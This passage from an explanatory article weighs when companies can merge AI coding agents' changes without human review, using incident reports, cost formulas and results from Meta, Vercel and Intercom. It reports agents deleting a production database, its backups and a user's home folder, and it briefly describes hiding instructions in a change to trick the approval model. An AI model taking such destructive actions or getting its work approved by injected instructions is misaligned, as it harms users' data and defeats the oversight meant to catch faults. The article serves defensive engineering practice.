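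The number of unpublished cases is also unknown. Crane went public because he wanted help from Railway and wanted to warn its other customers. Many companies would rather keep such a failure quiet, and a developer who restores the files from a backup may not think it worth mentioning. A deleted database with a written "confession" is also more likely to be reported than a faulty change from an agent, which may look like any other bug. Case reports are therefore a particularly poor guide to faulty changes, the failures that matter most for shipping code without review.

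These incidents don't allow a comparison with human error, because people also delete live databases but their mistakes rarely make international news. A fair comparison would need failure rates for people and agents who did similar work with the same access. Abdelwahab claims that a person who makes such a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going. In the case of the 48,000 files, however, the agent told the developer to stop and read about what it had broken, though only after the files were gone.

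Details also change as a story spreads. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says that the PocketOS agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources", but Crane's post contains no such instruction. OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a 30-hour outage, which is roughly how long the crisis had lasted when Crane wrote his post. Another AI-generated OECD summary, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), attributes outages at both the store and AWS to AI-assisted code, but Amazon disputes this for Cost Explorer. The AI Incident Database is more useful on that case because it lists Amazon's rebuttal beside the press reports. The number of entries in such collections reflects press coverage as well as failures.

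Incident counts from companies that sell safeguards need similar care, because these companies have little reason to look for jobs that went well. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, has published a collection of "horror stories" about coding agents. In one, an agent accidentally named a folder `~` and later tried to delete it, but the command referred to the user's home folder, which is what `~` normally means. Such collections are useful for finding cases worth checking.

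## How organisations decide which changes may ship without review

A company can't tell from incident reports how often agents' changes fail, so it has to measure that in its own systems. Several companies have started doing this, and some now merge many changes that nobody has read. Whether skipping review makes sense depends on how much time and money review takes and how much harm it prevents.

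### When a review is worth its cost

A company should skip review only if the expected loss that review would prevent is less than the cost of the review:

*p* × *c* × *L* < *R*

Here *p* is the chance that a change is harmful, *c* is the share of harmful changes that a reviewer would catch, *L* is the average loss from a harmful change, and *R* is the cost of one review.

Suppose 1% of changes are harmful, and a $50 review catches all of them. Review is then worth the money only if a harmful change costs the company more than $5,000. At $2,000 per harmful change, each review prevents an expected loss of $20, and at $100,000 it prevents an expected loss of $1,000. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful changes, the break-even cost rises to $10,000.

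The average loss is easy to underestimate. If 99 of every 100 harmful changes cost $2,000 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $12,000, and review is worth its price again. Review also costs more than the reviewer's time, because it delays the change.

A public benchmark supplies none of these four numbers. A company can estimate them by giving agents more freedom in stages.

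| Step | What the company learns that a public benchmark can't show |
|---|---|
| Test agents on its own past changes | How well they handle its code, tools and kinds of task |
| Let agents propose changes that people judge | How often its own reviewers object, and why |
| Let low-risk changes through | How often unreviewed changes fail in live use |
| Release to a small share of users | Which faults appear only with real users and data |
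| Watch for faults and undo them automatically | How long faults last and what they cost |

### Testing agents on past changes

Snowflake built SnowPR from its own merged pull requests, and Google has run similar tests. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) uses 178 bugs from the company's internal tracker, 78 reported by people and 100 by automated tools. The researchers selected the bugs because they thought a random sample would give little guidance on how to improve an agent. A company that wants to forecast failure rates instead needs a sample that resembles the work it plans to give the agent.

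Tasks that share a label such as "bug fix" or "feature" can still involve different kinds of changes. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* compares two benchmarks of feature work. Tasks in one change existing functions without adding or deleting any. The other removes at least 100 lines from a program and has the agent restore them. To check its sample for such differences, a team can measure how widely its completed changes spread across files, how much code they add or remove, and how central that code is.

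Asking a language model to predict which tasks an agent will complete is no substitute for running the agent on them. When Snowflake compared a model's predicted pass rates with the measured rates on 51 tasks, the rank correlation was only 0.18.

A company should test its review agent too. Yang and colleagues recommend applying their CRBugBench method to the company's own past bugs. In their open-source tests, the odds that an agent found a bug were about half as high in bug-fixing changes as in new features, after adjusting for size and other differences. So a company shouldn't assume it can safely leave bug fixes to a review agent.

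### Proposals that people still judge

While people still review every change, their corrections show what would have shipped without review. Meta's RACER agent does routine jobs, such as removing unused code, from prewritten instructions. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

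*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Tufano, Cambronero and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google developers reviewing an agent's fix wanted it to include a test that reproduces the bug. Such a test would be even more useful if nobody were going to read the fix.

A company can test its rule for skipping review before putting it into effect. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company had a language model label every pull request in one repository as high or low risk. For about three weeks, staff compared the labels with their own judgement and adjusted the model's instructions. The company then showed engineers the reasons for each label and let them dispute the label. Low-risk changes stopped needing a human reviewer only after these steps. Vercel had decided in advance to end the experiment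 if the share of reverted changes rose above 5.1%, three times the usual rate.

### Choosing the low-risk changes

The simplest rules allow only edits that can't affect what a program does. WordPress VIP's *Auto approvals* (2021) describes a bot that approves a pull request if every edit in it is on a short list, which includes changes to white space in PHP code.

Vercel's low-risk group is much broader and includes styling, documentation, tests, reorganised code and features that are still switched off. Changes to payments, security, data integrity and infrastructure should be labelled high risk, and a pull request that touches 100 or more files always is. The model labelled 92% of security changes high risk and the other 8% low risk. Some of that 8% may have been harmless, but a company would want to check each one.

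Someone could also get a change approved by hiding instructions to the model in it. Vercel therefore gives the model no tools, lets it return only two answers, and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. The company acknowledges that an attack could still succeed.

Meta uses several filters in a system called RADAR. A change from RACER must pass all of these steps to merge without review:

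1. The set of instructions that produced the change must have a clean 60-day record, with no production incidents, few reverts and enough merged changes to judge by.
2. The change must not touch certain code, such as code covered by financial-reporting rules.
3. A statistical model must rank the change among the 20% least likely to cause an incident, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a strong record.
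4. A review agent must find no sign of risk and rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
5. The change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

RADAR also limits how many changes from each set of instructions can merge in a day. It sends any change that fails a check to a human reviewer.

### Results from Meta, Vercel and Intercom

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

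Those ratios don't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR picks low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues give an example of how much this selection can matter. If their risk model flagged the riskiest 10% of changes and caught 60% of those that cause incidents, the other 90% would include the remaining 40%. The unflagged changes would then have less than one-thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged ones, whoever reviewed them.

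Some of the merged changes came from conventional programs that make a fixed edit without a language model. Others came from people, and human reviewers checked some of those after the merge. The record is therefore good evidence that a large company can skip prior review for selected changes, but weaker evidence about coding agents.

Vercel's comparison is between more similar changes, because both groups were labelled low-risk. Vercel reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that were reviewed (0.39%). But review was voluntary rather than randomly assigned, so engineers may have requested it for the changes that worried them.

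Vercel also reports that reviewers requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If that is a share of all 1,184, reviewers requested changes on about 2% of the ones they reviewed. This suggests that reviewers were still finding problems, though these may have been minor.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company, which makes customer-service software, approves over 19% of its pull requests without a human reviewer. In a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, none were reverted. Another 497 changes went live over the next four weeks with an agent as both author and reviewer, but Intercom gives no revert rate for them.

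One organisation reports that people reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures group changes by who wrote them, not by whether anyone reviewed them. Agents were involved in over 93% of pull requests, so people may have kept the hardest work for themselves.

The evidence that automatic approval saves time is stronger. Vercel's average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours. At the messaging company Customer.io, median approval time was 3.5 hours before the change and 33 minutes for AI-approved pull requests, according to *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. Meta claims a reduction of "over 330%", which can't be right as worded because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

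### How many clean changes are enough

A run of changes without a failure limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent changes is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean changes. Vercel's 671 clean changes give an upper limit of about 0.45%, or 0.6% by the more cautious method Vercel used. Intercom's pilot gives an upper limit of about 3%, which is no better than an ordinary revert rate.

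A company can combine the limit with the decision rule to work out how much evidence it needs before it drops a review that costs $50, assuming the review would catch every harmful change.

| Average loss from a harmful change | Failure rate at which review breaks even | Clean changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2.5% | 120 |
| $5,000 | 1% | 300 |
| $50,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |

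At around 230 unreviewed changes a week, Vercel's repository would need 13 weeks to reach 3,000 changes. A team with ten a week would need almost six years. One failure among *n* changes raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so a team would then need about 4,700 changes to show the same 0.1%.

The limit also assumes that the company has noticed every failure, but revert counts miss some, and the bugs in Patel and colleagues' benchmark typically went unfixed for about three months. It further assumes that changes succeed or fail independently, but a thousand copies of one mechanical edit will probably all work or all fail.

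### When a record stops applying

The 3/*n* limit applies to future changes only if they come from the same process as past ones. A new model may be better on average and still fail at things the old one did well. Yang and colleagues found that some upgrades to review agents caught more bugs overall but did worse on 8.9% of tasks, although with Claude Opus 5 the figure was at most 1.2%.

A new harness can change which files the agent reads, which tests it runs and when it stops. Stark, who describes automatic approval at the software company Ona, says the company treats swapping the AI model as a material change to its approval policy. Changing the review instructions or approval criteria also needs a senior manager's consent.

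Three thousand clean documentation changes are almost no evidence that the same agent can handle database migrations. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without carrying evidence over from one class to another. Meta similarly judges each set of RACER instructions on its own record.

After each update to the model or harness, a company can reasonably rerun its in-house tests, send more changes to reviewers for a while, and return to the earlier level of review if the results match the old ones. Discarding the whole record each time would be too strict, because models and harnesses change so often that no company would ever reach 3,000.

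### Limiting the damage

Staged release reduces *L*, the loss from a harmful change. In a canary release, the company first gives the new version to a small share of users, say 1%. Monitoring software compares the old and new versions on errors, speed and measures such as completed purchases. If the difference exceeds a preset limit, the system automatically restores the old version.

Suppose a fault would cost $100,000 if it reached every user. If the loss is proportional to the number of users affected, catching the fault when it has reached 1% of them cuts the loss to $1,000. If each change has a 1% chance of containing such a fault, the expected loss per change falls from $1,000 to $10, and a $50 review is no longer worth it.

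That calculation works only for faults that the monitoring detects and the company can reverse. A program that charges the wrong tax may raise no errors, and restoring the old code does not recover leaked data. The small first stage of a release can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 10,000 and the first stage handles 5,000 requests, there is a 61% chance that the fault never appears in that stage.

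Meta uses canary releases and monitors changes after deployment. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to undo it, even if no one reviewed it. New code there goes live an average of 12 minutes after merge, so fixes can also ship quickly.

Permission limits protect against damage that a new release can't undo. An agent that writes code usually doesn't need access to the live database, and it should not be able to change the approval rules, the monitoring or the backups. Jarmak advises keeping the means of recovery outside the area a failure can affect, but PocketOS's backups were inside it. Meta blocks automatic merging for any set of instructions with "test" in its name, so that agents can't alter the testing system without human oversight.

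### Measuring delivery in operation

Companies already track several measures that can show whether skipping review is doing harm. Besides the change failure rate, these include escaped defects (faults found only after release) and time to recover (how long the company takes to restore service after a failed deployment).

Deployment metrics such as change failure rate need careful interpretation when agents increase the volume of work. If a company goes from 100 deployments with 5 failures to 300 with 9, its change failure rate falls from 5% to 3%, but its customers experience nearly twice as many failures. These metrics are most informative when the company calculates them separately for reviewed and unreviewed changes of the same kind.

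DORA, part of Google Cloud, changed how it groups these measures in 2024. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), the change failure rate had not fitted well with the others. DORA moved time to recover into the speed group and added the rework rate as a second measure of stability.

DORA's 2025 survey found that teams using more AI tended to have less stable delivery (Google Cloud, 2025). TechTarget adds that the earlier link between AI use and slower delivery had disappeared. DORA's explanation is that AI speeds up development and exposes weaknesses later in the process, especially where automated testing and feedback are poor. The survey found a correlation, which doesn't prove that AI caused the instability.

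Fast teams can also be stable. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* sorts teams into seven groups, and the two that combined speed with stability made up 40% of respondents.

DORA's later report on the financial return from AI, whose findings Google published in June 2026, describes an early dip in productivity. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026) lists the causes as time spent learning the tools, extra work checking AI-written code, and bottlenecks in testing and change approval. Removing reviews would relieve the approval bottleneck, but the code would be checked less.

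Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports more alarming figures. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* uses 2026 data on 22,000 developers, in which 31% more pull requests merged without review and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* presents its data as a challenge to DORA's view that strong engineering practices protect a company. But the two increases don't show that the unreviewed changes caused the incidents. The size of pull requests also grew by 51.3%, and larger changes could fail more often even with review.

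### Whether to keep human review

The best argument for removing some reviews is that many accomplish little. Before Vercel's experiment, reviewers approved over half of the pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, but a styling edit gains little from waiting a day for a five-minute approval.

Skipping those reviews can also improve the remaining ones. Vercel's reviewers went from reviewing 13 pull requests a week to about five. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have found more because they had more time, or because they looked more closely at changes labelled high-risk.

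Intercom also argues that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused an outage. This shows that reviewers miss some faults, but not that review is useless, because if people review every change, they will have reviewed every one that fails, however many other faulty changes they stopped. In the one serious rollback during Vercel's experiment, a person had approved a change that the model labelled high risk, but a single case can't show how often reviewers are right.

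Review also has benefits that revert rates don't measure. Vercel separates checking that code works from agreeing on what to build, and accepts that people are needed to agree on what to build. In the .NET case, the agent's code worked, but the engineer realised that the project should not make the change. Reviewers also learn how the system works by reading each other's changes. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of that knowledge acceptable for the changes RADAR handles now, but warn that it may not be acceptable as RADAR handles more.

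The published results therefore support skipping review for narrow groups of changes that are easy to undo, in companies with good tests and monitoring, but not for changes to payments, security or stored data, which Vercel still sends to people. A company could decide the cases in between by sending a random sample of low-risk changes to reviewers, perhaps one in twenty. It could then use the problems they caught to estimate directly how much harm review would have prevented in the other nineteen.
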